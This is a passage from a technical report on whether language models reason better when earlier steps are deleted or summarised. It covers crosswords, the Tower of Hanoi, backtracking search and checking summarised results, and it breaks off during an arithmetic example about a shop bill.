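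The gain from training does not come from shortness alone. On the 90 AIME problems, with a smaller summariser, accuracy was 55.3% with untrained summaries and 59.3% with trained ones. When the summariser was trained only to stay within the length limit, it wrote summaries of about 139 tokens and accuracy fell to 48.1%, about 5 points below full context on the same problems. Deleting earlier steps can therefore hurt accuracy in contest mathematics when the summary is poor enough.

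### Appended summaries, rewritten summaries and longer budgets

The multiplication test and the main experiments stored their summaries differently. In the multiplication test, the summariser read the previous summary and replaced it with a new one. This keeps the state short, but a fact has to survive every rewrite. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of keeping a fact, the fact would have a 66% chance of surviving eight rewrites and a 19% chance of surviving 32.

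In the main experiments, the system appended each new summary to the earlier ones, so a fact needed to be recorded only once, but the state grew. For mathematics and Zebra, Cao and Xie limited the growth by keeping only the first summary and the seven latest. A 32K run produces at most eight summaries, so this limit has an effect only at larger budgets. For Sokoban and Futoshiki they kept every summary, which can take up more than 16,000 tokens at 128K. Cao and Xie never compared appending with rewriting on the same task, so their results don't establish which is better.

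At 128K, the trained summaries' lead over full context grew to 8.0 points on mathematics with the 4B solver, 17.2 on Zebra, 5.5 on Sokoban and 2.6 on Futoshiki. These figures count a run as wrong if it uses up its budget without answering. When the system forces such runs to answer, the other leads shrink slightly and the Zebra lead shrinks to 11.0 points, so part of the Zebra advantage comes from answering within the budget more often.

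Extra time also made up for poor summaries, but only on some tasks. On mathematics with the 4B solver, the advantage of trained over untrained summaries fell from 1.6 points at 32K to zero at 128K. Cao and Xie suggest that the solver had time to rebuild what the untrained summaries left out. On Sokoban and Futoshiki, the untrained summaries were still worse than full context at 128K, so a half-solved grid seems much harder to recover than a lost equation.

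At 128K, Reasoning Cache beat the trained summaries by 4.2 points on mathematics with the 4B solver and by 2.6 points on Zebra. On Futoshiki it was 6.1 points behind, partly because it could carry a mistaken conclusion that a puzzle had no solution from one attempt to the next. If it had stopped at its first complete answer, it would have scored 49.9%, above the trained summaries' 47.2%.

### How far the result depends on a weak solver

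The full-context scores in these experiments are low for reasons that may not apply to other models. Cao and Xie chose two solvers with a "relatively short effective context" to leave room for improvement. On mathematics, full-context runs tended to answer early or fall into loops of repeated text. On the puzzles, the solvers often wrote that they were giving up, and most of those runs then became repetitive. Simply copying the recent text nearly eliminated the 4B solver's loops on mathematics.

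Looping is much more common in small models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found it in 76% of answers from R1-Distill 1.5B and 37% from the 32B version under low-temperature sampling, in which the model nearly always picks its most likely token. Cao and Xie used a higher temperature, at which loops are rarer. Larger models also loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, including closed commercial ones, and *SokoBench* (2026) found models repeating the same move on long Sokoban corridors until they ran out of tokens.

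A running-sum task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to what scale can fix. At every turn the model looked up a number and added it to a total, and its accuracy per turn fell as its own output accumulated. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history with a chosen share of wrong answers. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had declined. But wrong answers in the history led to more mistakes even in the large models. Deleting the history reduced this effect, which is another reason restarts might help.

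Models trained to think before answering did not copy their earlier mistakes in this way. Sinha and colleagues give as a possible reason that the system had already removed the models' thinking from previous turns. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a strong reasoning model with all its earlier reasoning in view would gain from deletion.

Several other experiments suggest that the content of the history matters more than its length. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced five models' earlier replies in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had them write the last reply again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average. On a smaller set, they rose by 6.9 points with the short replacement and by 6.8 with one as long as the original replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took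 96 replies in which GPT-5.2 had carried over an error or a mistaken assumption, and replaced its earlier replies with filler of equal length. All 96 problems disappeared. This is weaker evidence, because replacing the earlier replies also removed the errors that the model could have carried over.

The number of items may matter as well. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on processing many easy items in one prompt and combining the results. All scored below 20% at 2,000 items. Using filler to more than double the length of the text, without adding items, made little difference. In the multiplication test, the number of finished problems and the number of tokens increase together, so the results don't show which of them harms the solver.

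Accuracy can also fall during long reasoning without the reasoning getting worse, because easy problems finish early and leave the hard ones. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found that accuracy among unfinished solutions declined after about 2,000 tokens even though the solutions still in progress were improving. The multiplication test avoids this effect because its late problems are as easy as its early ones.

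Stronger models are still less accurate on long inputs. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on chains of simple logical rules. Most scored close to chance once the chain had more than ten steps, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 67% at twenty steps. In a separate test of four open models, accuracy on questions that needed no chaining fell from 99% to 86% when the rules grew from 133 to 2,604 tokens. But those rules are part of the question, so deleting only the model's own reasoning would not shorten them.

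The gaps of 24 to 41 points in the multiplication test are therefore probably close to the maximum, and a large reasoning model might show no gap on a list of 64. This doubt applies less to the differences between the written states, because all five gave the solver a short context. Cao and Xie tested no solver larger than four billion parameters, so we don't know how long a list would have to be before a stronger model did better with its finished work removed from the context.

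## Holding a large structure: crosswords and the Tower of Hanoi

A crossword solver has to keep the whole half-filled grid, because each word supplies letters for the words that cross it, whereas a model working through a list of multiplications does not need its earlier answers to compute the next one. For this reason, Aghajohari and colleagues chose CrossWordBench, a set of crosswords, to try to break Delethink, which restarts a model from the question and a copy of its latest text.

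### How the crosswords work

*CrossWordBench* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to generate puzzles from lists of words and clues. The main English set has 100 puzzles on 7×7 grids and 100 on 14×14 grids, and many of the clues are cryptic. The prompt gives the grid as rows of ones and zeros, with ones marking blocked cells, followed by the clues. Under Delethink the prompt stays in view, so a model can always see the clues and the shape of the grid, though it can lose its earlier answers.

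Leng and colleagues score a finished puzzle in three ways: the share of words that are right, the share of letters that are right, and the share of crossings at which the two words agree. The last is

consistency = (1/|I|) Σ 1{a[j] = d[k]}

where I is the set of crossings, and the term in the sum is 1 if letter j of the across word a equals letter k of the down word d, and 0 otherwise. A grid can be consistent and still wrong. On the 7×7 puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini made 89.1% of crossings agree but got only 58.7% of the words right.

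Large grids are harder even when the model can see all its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 got 64.6% of the words right on small grids and 47.2% on large ones, and the share of crossings where the two words agreed fell from 67.8% to 35.6%. Newer models are much stronger, but the early results are still relevant to deletion because the reasoning models did better on words with more crossing letters, while the other models did not. A reasoning model apparently uses the letters it has already found, so it should do worse when it can no longer see them.

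### The loss on large grids

Aghajohari and colleagues gave the crosswords to GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The context held at most 16K tokens of reasoning in one setting and 8K in the other, and each cut kept half of that. Neither model had been trained or instructed to work this way. Aghajohari and colleagues report in the preprint that both models roughly matched their full-context performance on the 7×7 grids and fell below it on the 14×14 grids.

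The conference version gives figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B in the 16K setting. Its chart shows two scores for each grid size, and the lower ones appear to be Delethink's, because the text states that Delethink lags on the large grids. The other figures in this table are derived from Leng and colleagues' averages for the puzzles.

| | 7×7 | 14×14 |
|---|---|---|
| Words per puzzle | 12 | 35 |
| Cells to fill | 30 | 107 |
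| Crossings | about 13 | about 42 |
| Words right, full context | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| Words right, Delethink | 32.2% | 19.7% |
| Gap | +0.5 | +4.5 |

On a typical large grid, the model finds about 8.4 words with full context and 6.8 with Delethink, a loss of about a fifth.

The loss seems specific to the crosswords, because these models lost almost nothing elsewhere at the same 16K setting. Aghajohari and colleagues counted a problem as solved if most of a model's attempts agreed on the right answer. By that measure, GPT-OSS-120B solved one fewer problem with Delethink than with full context on each of two AIME contests. On GPQA-Diamond, it solved 161 questions with Delethink and 159 with full context, while Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 138 either way.

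The 8K setting is harder to interpret. Aghajohari and colleagues write that the loss on large crosswords was greatest there, but Qwen3-30B-A3B also fell behind on ordinary contest problems with an 8K context. Some of the extra loss on crosswords must therefore come from the model's general need for a longer context.

The tie on the small grids is weaker evidence than it looks. In Leng and colleagues' tests, scores on 100 small puzzles usually had standard errors of 1.5 to 2 points. If the Delethink scores are about as noisy, a true gap of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Small puzzles also probably need less reasoning, so more solutions may finish before the first cut. The large grids therefore probably combine a bigger structure with more frequent deletion, and the scores can't separate the effects of the two.

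The low baseline also limits what the test can show, because a model that finds 24% of the words with full context cannot lose more than 24 points. The grid it has to remember contains only eight or nine correct words, plus any wrong guesses. A stronger solver could lose more points, though it might also be better at writing down what it needs.

### Was the tail too small?

Aghajohari and colleagues explain the loss by the size of the task's state, meaning the grid and its entries, which they write can exceed the capacity of the tail. This is easy to check for the grid itself. Each cell holds one of 26 letters or nothing, so a 14×14 grid needs at most

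196 × log₂ 27 ≈ 932 bits

The prompt already shows which cells are blocked, so storing the 107 open cells of an average puzzle takes only about 510 bits, and a 7×7 grid takes about 140.

The grid fits easily in the tail even as a plain list, though models do not write in an optimal code. If an entry such as "14 Across: HOTEL" takes eight tokens, 35 entries take 280. The 8,192-token tail in the 16K setting has room for 29 copies of the list, and the 4,096-token tail in the 8K setting has room for 14.

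A solver's notes take more room. Suppose a five-letter across clue is "Place to stay" and the down word starting at its third letter has the clue "Guide". The model guesses TUTOR for the down word, which makes the across word HOTEL and rules out HOUSE. If the down word is later found to be USHER, HOUSE is possible again. A model that had noted only "not HOUSE" would wrongly keep excluding it, so the notes need to include the reason as well. With five candidates for each of 35 clues and 20 tokens for each candidate and its reason, the notes come to 3,500 tokens, which is less than half of the longer tail but most of the shorter one.

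So in the 8K setting, the tail could have been too small if the model needed all its notes. In the 16K setting, it seems more likely that the model never wrote the state where the tail would keep it. A verbatim tail holds the grid only if the model has recently copied it out. A word that the model found 20,000 tokens ago and never repeated is lost, even if the tail has room for the whole grid.

Copying the list once near the end of each chunk would prevent this, and in the 16K setting the copies would take up less than 4% of the model's writing. But a model that writes as if all its earlier text will stay visible has no reason to copy the list. It learns from ordinary mathematical writing to repeat an equation before using it, but it doesn't learn the same habit from crossword solving, because people write each word into the grid once and then look at the grid.

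Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that models need training for tasks whose state "cannot be compressed into the carried context". Training cannot fit a state into a space that is too small for it, so this conclusion is puzzling if taken literally. But training could help a great deal if the state fits and the model has not learned to write it. The preprint states more plainly that solved words may disappear if the model does not carry them forward. It also reports that both models still produced a fair number of valid solutions under deletion, which would give reinforcement learning something to reward.

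Cao and Xie's results on Futoshiki, a number-grid puzzle, support this second reading. A better summariser removed an 11-point loss with the same length limit on each summary. However, their solver was much smaller and their system kept every summary, so the comparison is only suggestive.

To test directly whether the missing grid causes the gap, a program could add the current grid to the prompt after each cut, as Cao and Xie's program did with the finished multiplications. If the gap remained, the model needed its candidates and reasons too. Aghajohari and colleagues did not try this, and they report only the share of correct words. The consistency score would also have helped, because words found in different chunks, without the model seeing both at once, should clash more often where they cross.

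If the model forgets the answer to an easy clue, it can solve the clue again. It is more likely to permanently lose a word that it needed several crossing letters to find, because it has to recover those letters first.

### A million moves with only the current position

The Tower of Hanoi has a much longer solution than any crossword, but its state is tiny. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

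Because smaller disks always lie on top of larger ones, it is enough to know which peg each disk is on. There are 3^20 possible positions, so a position needs

20 × log₂ 3 ≈ 31.7 bits

This is about a sixteenth of the information in an average 14×14 crossword.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a system called MAKER to solve the 20-disk puzzle without a single wrong move. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write long reasoning before it answers. Each move went like this:

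1. A program gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model writes the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards the response if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The program collects more responses to the same prompt until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move, and everything else disappears.

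The model sees the previous move because the position alone may not be enough to follow the strategy. A standard procedure for the Tower of Hanoi alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it, so the player has to know which kind of move came last.

Deletion alone would not have produced a perfect run. For short responses, the model made an error about once in a thousand moves, which would mean around a thousand errors in a million moves. Voting reduces this sharply. If the model is right with probability p, the errors are independent and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, then the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

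1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a billion per move, and the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is 99.9%. With p = 0.99, the chance of finishing without an error would be 34%.

The errors were not fully independent. On some moves the model was wrong unusually often, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long responses were wrong about 10% of the time, and that discarding long or badly formatted responses left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

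Errors would be hard to repair later, because every assignment of disks to pegs is a legal position. If a wrong position won the vote, the next call would continue from it, with no history to check it against. The system therefore has to catch each error before it discards the history.

The short state also makes the voting practical. Two responses count as the same only if they match exactly, which is a reasonable rule for one move and 20 disk positions. It would fail for free-form notes, since two good summaries rarely use the same words. Asking for many moves in one response would cause a similar problem, because responses with errors in different places would seldom match. With p = 0.999, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that a reliable solution would cost about 2.7 times as much with 1,000 moves per response as with one, and about 22,000 times as much with 10,000.

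### What the Hanoi result says about the gap

Meyerson and colleagues did not run the 20-disk puzzle with full context, and could hardly have done so, because even at five tokens per move the list of moves alone would exceed five million tokens, far beyond a window of one million. They compare their result with earlier tests in which reasoning models wrote the whole solution in one response. Those models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more. MAKER differs from those tests in its voting and filtering as well as its short context, so the comparison doesn't give a gap as this report defines it.

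In trial runs without filtering or voting, Meyerson and colleagues sampled moves from puzzles of different sizes, gave several models the correct current position each time, and measured how often they got the next move wrong. The error rate barely changed as the number of disks increased. This fits the result from the multiplication lists, where a small model kept its accuracy much better when its finished work was out of view. The trial runs show that a model can work equally well at any point in a very long task if its prompt stays short and complete. They didn't include a version with the history left in, so they don't show how much accuracy deleting it saved.

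*LEAD* (2026) makes the missing comparison on two smaller puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places on a line by sliding and jumping. In one arrangement, all the reasoning and earlier moves stay in the context. In the other, which the paper calls atomic decomposition, the model sees only the current state and writes one move and the next state. This format lets the researchers distinguish choosing a wrong move from writing down the wrong result of a right one. The second error matters particularly when earlier steps are deleted, because the next step receives only the written result.

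Checkers Jumping, like the Tower of Hanoi, can have a long solution even though each position takes little memory to store. With ten pieces on each side and one empty cell, the solution takes 120 moves, but a position has only 21 cells with three possible contents each, or about 33 bits.

### Knowing what to keep

In both puzzles, the designers knew in advance what information the model would need at each move, so they could fix the format in the prompt and check each response against it. The model never had to decide which parts of its work to keep.

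The model in MAKER did not have to find a method either, because it was given one. Meyerson and colleagues separate insight, finding a plan, from execution, carrying it out, and deliberately tested only execution. Being given the strategy may not have helped the model much, since it is the one language models most often suggest when they are not given one. Even so, the run does not show that a model could plan a task of this length while seeing only its latest position.

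A crossword lies somewhere in between. Its grid has a known format, and a program could record it as easily as the positions of the disks. Marking each word as firm or tentative would add one bit per word, or 35 bits in all. It is much less clear in advance which rejected candidates will matter again, because that depends on which current words are wrong. The model also has to work out the words, whereas the strategy in the Tower of Hanoi determines every move.

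Leng and colleagues tried an interactive mode in which a model that reads images gives one answer at a time and a program redraws the grid after each answer. Only the last four rounds of conversation stay in the context. This would be a good test of whether giving the model the current grid helps, but most of the models got their first word wrong on most puzzles, before they had anything to remember.

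Meyerson and colleagues have also begun to let models choose the steps. In a more general version of MAKER, some model calls split a problem into two simpler ones and propose a way to combine the results, and other calls vote on the proposals. They describe early results on multiplying large numbers as promising, but there are already well-known ways to split up multiplication. They leave open which important tasks can't be split up, or can be split only in ways that a system couldn't feasibly find.

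None of these experiments tests a structure too big for the written state. A table of 10,000 unrelated numbers, for example, would not fit in an 8,192-token tail, because each number takes at least one token. If a later step could depend on any entry, training the model to write better notes would not be enough. The system would need a larger state or a place outside the context where the model could look the numbers up.

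## Backtracking after failed attempts have been deleted

The model in the Tower of Hanoi experiment never had to backtrack, because the strategy in its prompt gave the right move every time. Most hard puzzles have no such strategy. The solver has to guess, may find out only much later that the guess was wrong, and then has to return to an earlier choice and try something else. The solver still needs to know that an attempt failed, even though the attempt seems the safest text to delete because none of it belongs in the answer.

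### What a search has to remember

Depth-first search is the standard way to backtrack. It follows one line of choices as far as possible, and when that line fails, it goes back to the most recent choice that still has an untried option. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Anna, Ben and Clara, under three rules:

1. Anna and Ben cannot both come.
2. At least one of Ben and Clara has to come.
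3. Clara comes only if Ben does.

A person can see that Ben has to come. Depth-first search finds this out mechanically, by taking the guests in order and trying "yes" before "no". After each failure, the system can delete the whole attempt and keep only a short state:

| Attempt | Result | State after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Anna yes, Ben yes | Breaks rule 1 | Anna yes ("no" untried); Ben no (nothing untried) |
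| Anna yes, Ben no, Clara yes | Breaks rule 3 | Anna yes ("no" untried); Ben no (nothing untried); Clara no (nothing untried) |
| Anna yes, Ben no, Clara no | Breaks rule 2 | Anna no (nothing untried) |
| Anna no, Ben yes, Clara yes | Works | – |

With n guests there are 2^n combinations, and the search may have to try a large share of them, but the state never has more than n entries. For 30 guests, that means over a billion combinations and at most 30 entries.

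Suppose that after the third attempt the system also deletes the record that "Anna yes" has failed. Only the question remains, as at the start of the search. A solver that always tries "yes" first will repeat the same three attempts, lose them again, and never finish.

The record of a failed choice also has to be deleted once the earlier choice that caused the failure changes. "Ben yes" failed in the first attempt only because Anna was coming, and the solution includes Ben. Ben's entry is therefore deleted from the table when Anna's changes.

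A solver that chooses at random can escape the loop. If it picks "yes" and "no" equally often, it will return to the failed branch once more on average before it picks "no" for Anna. Language models also choose at random, but they have strong preferences. A model that picks "yes" 95% of the time will return 19 more times on average. Without a record of failed attempts, no solver can establish that a problem has no solution.

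On some problems, a random search needs almost no memory. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with a limited context to a program that has to find out whether two points in a network are connected. The program can move from point to point at random and remember little more than its current position. For a network of N points, this takes memory proportional to log N, far too little to list the points already visited. With 1,000 points, the position takes 10 bits and a step counter about 30. But the walk can need over a hundred million steps, most of them to points it has already visited, and if it never reaches the second point, the program can conclude only that the two are probably not connected.

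### Deleting a branch once it has returned a result

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, built the bookkeeping of depth-first search into the text that a model writes. The model marks the start of a branch with the token CALL, the end of its working with SEP, and the end of the branch's result with RETURN. A program then applies one rule:

C CALL T SEP A RETURN ⇒ C A

Here C is everything before the branch, T is the working inside it and A is the result. Branches can contain other branches, and the program always reduces the innermost finished one. In the dinner example, the model would open a branch for "Anna yes" and, inside it, others for Ben and Clara. When the outer branch returns the result that "Anna yes" fails, the notes about Ben and Clara stop being valid, and the program deletes them as part of T.

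The cached entries for C stay because the model wrote C before the branch began. The system recomputes the entries for A because the text before it has changed. As in a restart, only text carries over from T.

The result can also begin with a new CALL, which lets the model replace a long description of the problem with an updated one. In Einstein's puzzle, a house puzzle like Zebra, with five houses and five attributes, the longest text shrinks from 151,192 tokens without deletion to 7,705 with the basic rule and 3,335 with these replacements.

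Yang and colleagues prove that PENCIL can match the time and memory use of a Turing machine, up to a constant factor. A Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If a Turing machine solves a problem in t steps using s cells of tape, some transformer using PENCIL can solve it with a number of tokens proportional to t and a context proportional to s. Ordinary chain of thought needs a context proportional to t.

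The proof depends on how often the model shortens its text. The model in the proof waits until its text is more than twice as long as its state. With a state of 1,000 tokens, it writes roughly 1,000 tokens of new work for every 1,000 it copies, so copying only about doubles the total. Rewriting the state after every step would instead multiply the running time by the length of the state.

The proof also needs an exact definition of an adequate state, which has two conditions. First, the model must write the same next token after the state as after the full text. Second, if two texts have the same state, they must still have the same state after the model adds the same words to both. In the dinner example, the bare question is not an adequate state, because it is the same at the start and after three failures, but the search should continue with "Anna yes" at the start and "Anna no" after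 the failures.

Yang and colleagues trained very small models from scratch to imitate the steps of a search program. In 3-SAT, the model decides whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x1 or not x2 or x3". QBF (quantified Boolean formulas) adds variables for which the formula has to hold whether they are true or false.

| Task | Model size | Ordinary chain of thought | PENCIL | Longest text, without and with deletion |
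|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, 10 variables | 10.6 million parameters | 50% | 100% | 13,804 / 2,507 tokens |
| QBF, 10 variables | 10.6 million parameters | 73% | 100% | 151,661 / 649 tokens |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5×5 | 25.2 million parameters | 25% | 97% | 151,192 / 3,335 tokens |

These differences are much too large to attribute to deletion. All the models had a context window of 2,048 tokens, and the researchers cut off whatever did not fit. On the larger problems, the model with ordinary chain of thought therefore never had its full reasoning in context. It scored 50% on 3-SAT, where half the formulas had a solution, so it did no better than guessing.

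When the full text fits in the context, the difference mostly disappears. Both methods scored 99% on Einstein's puzzle with three houses. When Yang and colleagues removed the context limit on QBF problems with up to six variables, PENCIL's remaining advantage was that it learned with less computation. The search program also set in advance what each branch should return, so the models had to learn to follow that format but did not have to work out what was worth keeping.

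### Thousands of summaries in one search

PENCIL's theorem assumes an idealised transformer that attends only to the highest-scoring tokens and can represent very large position numbers exactly. Brösamle and Eckstein (*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, 2026) show that such assumptions matter. When they took an earlier proof about ordinary chain of thought and rounded its numbers to a common 16-bit format, the construction confused tape position 7 with position 6.

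They prove a similar theorem for ordinary attention with rounded numbers and a model that restarts from its latest summary alone. The length of each stretch between summaries is proportional to the memory the Turing machine uses, and the total length is proportional to its running time. However, no single model works for every problem size, because the model's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the largest memory allowed. With ordinary chain of thought, they must grow with the logarithm of the longest running time, which can be far greater. For a model with the dimensions of GPT-3, the construction handles about 8,000 cells of memory if the Turing machine's program is small.

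The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also assumes that each summary contains everything on the tape. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore trained small models to imitate a depth-first search on very hard 9×9 Sudokus. At each step, the search program picks the cell with the fewest possible digits, lists those digits and tries the smallest. If the digits are 6 and 8 and the search rejects 6, the cell's next entry lists only 8. The summary, written about every 512 tokens, contains the original clues and the latest entry for each cell on the current path. It records a failure only by omitting the rejected digit, without giving a reason.

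These experiments include a full-context baseline. A six-layer model with 19 million parameters learned the search well with summaries. A model of the same size that kept everything in view trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, but failed on puzzles with solutions well short of that length. With two more layers, the full-context model was nearly perfect up to the limit. The smaller model therefore did clearly better with summaries, mostly because its full-context version lacked the capacity for long texts. Training the smaller full-context model for longer also helped, though mainly on shorter solutions.

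Brösamle and Eckstein then trained a larger model, with 85 million parameters, on puzzles whose solutions took at most 4,096 tokens. With summaries, it solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest. Each of those 100 takes the search program 1 million to 9 million tokens, or about 2,000 to 18,000 summaries. That score requires fatal errors in fewer than about one in 25,000 stretches between summaries.

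Unlike MAKER, the system that solved the Tower of Hanoi, the Sudoku model has no voting to catch its errors. So repeated rewriting does not have to lose information, at least when the state has a fixed format and every entry follows from simple rules. Sudoku also suits this method because the state never grows beyond 81 cells, however long the search takes.

### A note about the failed branch

A general language model doesn't try its options in a fixed order, so its current position doesn't reveal which ones it has already rejected. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, present a system for this case called Pyligent. The model writes one numbered step at a time. When it decides that it has gone wrong, it writes a backtrack action that names an earlier step and gives a reason, and a program cuts the text back to that step. The program has three ways of treating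 the failure:

- **Reset:** it deletes the failed branch and keeps no record of it.
- **Preserve:** it deletes the branch but leaves the model's backtrack action in the text.
- **Trace:** it deletes the branch and inserts a short note, with the reason for the failure and the first and last steps of the branch.

After a reset, the model can keep repeating the same failed branch. The most important thing to record in the note is the branch's first step, so that the model knows which option not to choose again. If a cell has four possible digits, the model may need notes on three failed digits at once, so a new note should not replace the old ones.

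Beresnev and colleagues tested the notes on 4×4 Sudokus with Qwen3-4B. Every step contains the complete grid, so after a cut the model still sees the position it has returned to. It loses almost nothing except the record of the failure, which makes this a good test of that record's value. Versions with notes solved notably more puzzles than versions without them under both training procedures they compared. The best version with notes solved 82% of a mixed-difficulty set.

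Part of that benefit may come from practice, since the models with notes had also trained on continuing after a note. The experiment shows that a note is better than no note, but because no version kept the whole failed branch in view, it doesn't show whether a note makes up for everything the deletion removes.

The largest improvement in the same work, 72.7 points, comes instead from practising on failed branches during training. In the hidden-graph task, a model has to find a path through a network while seeing only the exits from its current position. Qwen3-0.6B solved 76.5% of these problems after Pyligent's training and 3.8% after training only on successful solutions. The version trained only on successful solutions had seen hardly any failures in training and backtracked 0.47 times per problem, compared with 2.14 times for the Pyligent version. The comparison therefore doesn't measure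 what a model loses when it can't see its failed branches.

Training on failures can help even when the model never backtracks. On Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, the Pyligent model solved 50% of the problems, while the model trained on successes solved 29%. The Pyligent model backtracked in fewer than one in eight of its solutions to the problems that only it solved.

A model can backtrack to the right step and still make a bad choice there. When Beresnev and colleagues trained Sudoku models longer on failed branches, the models returned to the right place more often but usually solved fewer puzzles.

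### Failed attempts that stay in view

Keeping every failed attempt in the context doesn't guarantee good backtracking. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests models on programming problems that they must work through by hand. One problem, Word Search, requires the model to trace a word through neighbouring cells of a letter grid without using any cell twice. The task requires depth-first search but no arithmetic.

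QwQ, an open reasoning model from 2025, could see its whole search. It explored only 4.9 distinct paths per problem on average and kept returning to paths it had already found to be dead ends. In one run it followed the same eight-cell path more than once, getting stuck at the same letter each time. Its accuracy fell steadily as the words got longer, and it rarely succeeded with 20-letter words.

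Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 look for such problems in QwQ's wrong answers across the whole benchmark, and it found backtracking failures in 89.2% of them and retrieval failures in 71.1%. Backtracking failures include exploring too few alternatives, which is true of many wrong answers almost by definition. A comparison with right answers is more informative. On the easiest level, wrong solutions went back and forth between incorrect results 1.03 times on average, compared with 0.2 times for right solutions.

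Some retrieval failures were very simple. In the Two Sum task, the model has to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. QwQ got 98% of its sums right, but in one case it correctly worked out that it needed 31,753 and then wrote that this number was not in the list, although it had processed the number earlier.

Ding and colleagues extended Qwen3-8B's context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, but its accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points on each of the three difficulty levels, even though they estimate that the two harder levels need at least 100,000 tokens of reasoning.

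A long transcript contains the failed paths but usually no list of them. To avoid repeating one, the model has to find the right passage and recognise from the later steps that the path failed. A one-line note at the fork would probably be easier to use, although Ding and colleagues did not test one. Given their results, a gap near zero on search tasks may mean that the short state contains everything the solver needs, or that the full-context model was making poor use of its own record.

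Failed attempts can lower a model's accuracy if nothing marks them as failures. Madaan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini several earlier solutions to each AIME 2025 problem as material for a new attempt. When all the earlier solutions were wrong, accuracy was much lower than with a random selection, especially for o3-mini. The prompt told the models to treat the solutions as unverified but did not tell them that the solutions were wrong. A summary that repeats a failed derivation without noting that it failed could mislead a model in the same way.

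### Which part of a failed attempt has to survive

When a contradiction rules out a branch, the solver needs to know only which option it rejected and which earlier choices applied at the time. It can lose all the steps that led to the contradiction. The Sudoku summaries contain only this information, and they supported searches of millions of tokens.

Keeping the reason for a failure as well can save time. In the dinner example, "Anna yes, Ben no" fails whatever Clara does, and the contradiction comes from rules 2 and 3, which don't mention Anna. The solver could note that Ben has to come, which would still be true after it changed Anna's answer. Without that note, a search that tried "no" first for Ben would reach the same contradiction twice, and in a large problem it might do so thousands of times. Modern SAT solvers, the programs that engineers use for such problems, store these reasons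 to avoid repeating work.

The reason for rejecting an attempt is essential when the rejection might be mistaken. *Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for answers. It lists the criteria a right answer has to meet, searches for a candidate, and checks the candidate in a separate stage. If the check fails, the agent resumes its search with a list of its earlier answers, the reasons they failed and the criteria still unmet. The agent can also clear its context at any time by writing a summary of the evidence and failed hypotheses it chooses to keep. It then continues from the question and the summary.

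A web page with the wrong date could make a web agent reject the right person. If the agent's notes record only that the person failed the check, it has no reason to reconsider when it finds a better source. A Sudoku solver could derive a contradiction again from the clues, but a web agent cannot work out from the question what the page contained. Its notes should therefore name the failed criterion and the source. They should also distinguish candidates the evidence rules out from those the agent merely failed to confirm, because summaries sometimes turn open issues into conclusions.

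Ma and colleagues compared summaries that the agent chose when to write with automatic summaries, in the same format, at 90% of the context limit. On 185 questions from BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, the agent scored 65.2% with its own timing and 55.0% with the automatic summaries. With its own timing, it typically wrote its first summary after 67,500 tokens instead of 231,400, and it searched for almost twice as many turns. The earlier clearing and longer search could explain the whole difference, and Ma and colleagues did not measure how much the rejection notes contribute.

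If space is short, the solver should prioritize reasons it could not work out again. It can drop the explanation for a proven contradiction and lose only time, as long as it keeps the rejected option and the choices that led there. But if it drops the explanation for a doubtful rejection, it may never return to the right answer.

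## Re-checking earlier work from a summary

A solver may have to doubt other earlier results besides rejected candidates. Any number in a summary can be wrong, and the summary usually leaves out the steps that would show where the mistake happened.

### Three ways to check a result

Suppose a shop buys 48 lamps at £17 each and 35 clocks at £12 each, and pays £90 for delivery. A model works out the bill:

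1. 48 × 17 = 816
2. 35 × 12 = 410
3. 816 + 410 = 1,226
4. 1,226 + 90 = 1,316

Line 2 should give 420, so the correct total is £1,326. The system then replaces the four lines with the summary "The bill comes to £1,316."

The model could find the bad multiplication and add 10 to the total by rereading the four lines, but it can't do this once they are gone.
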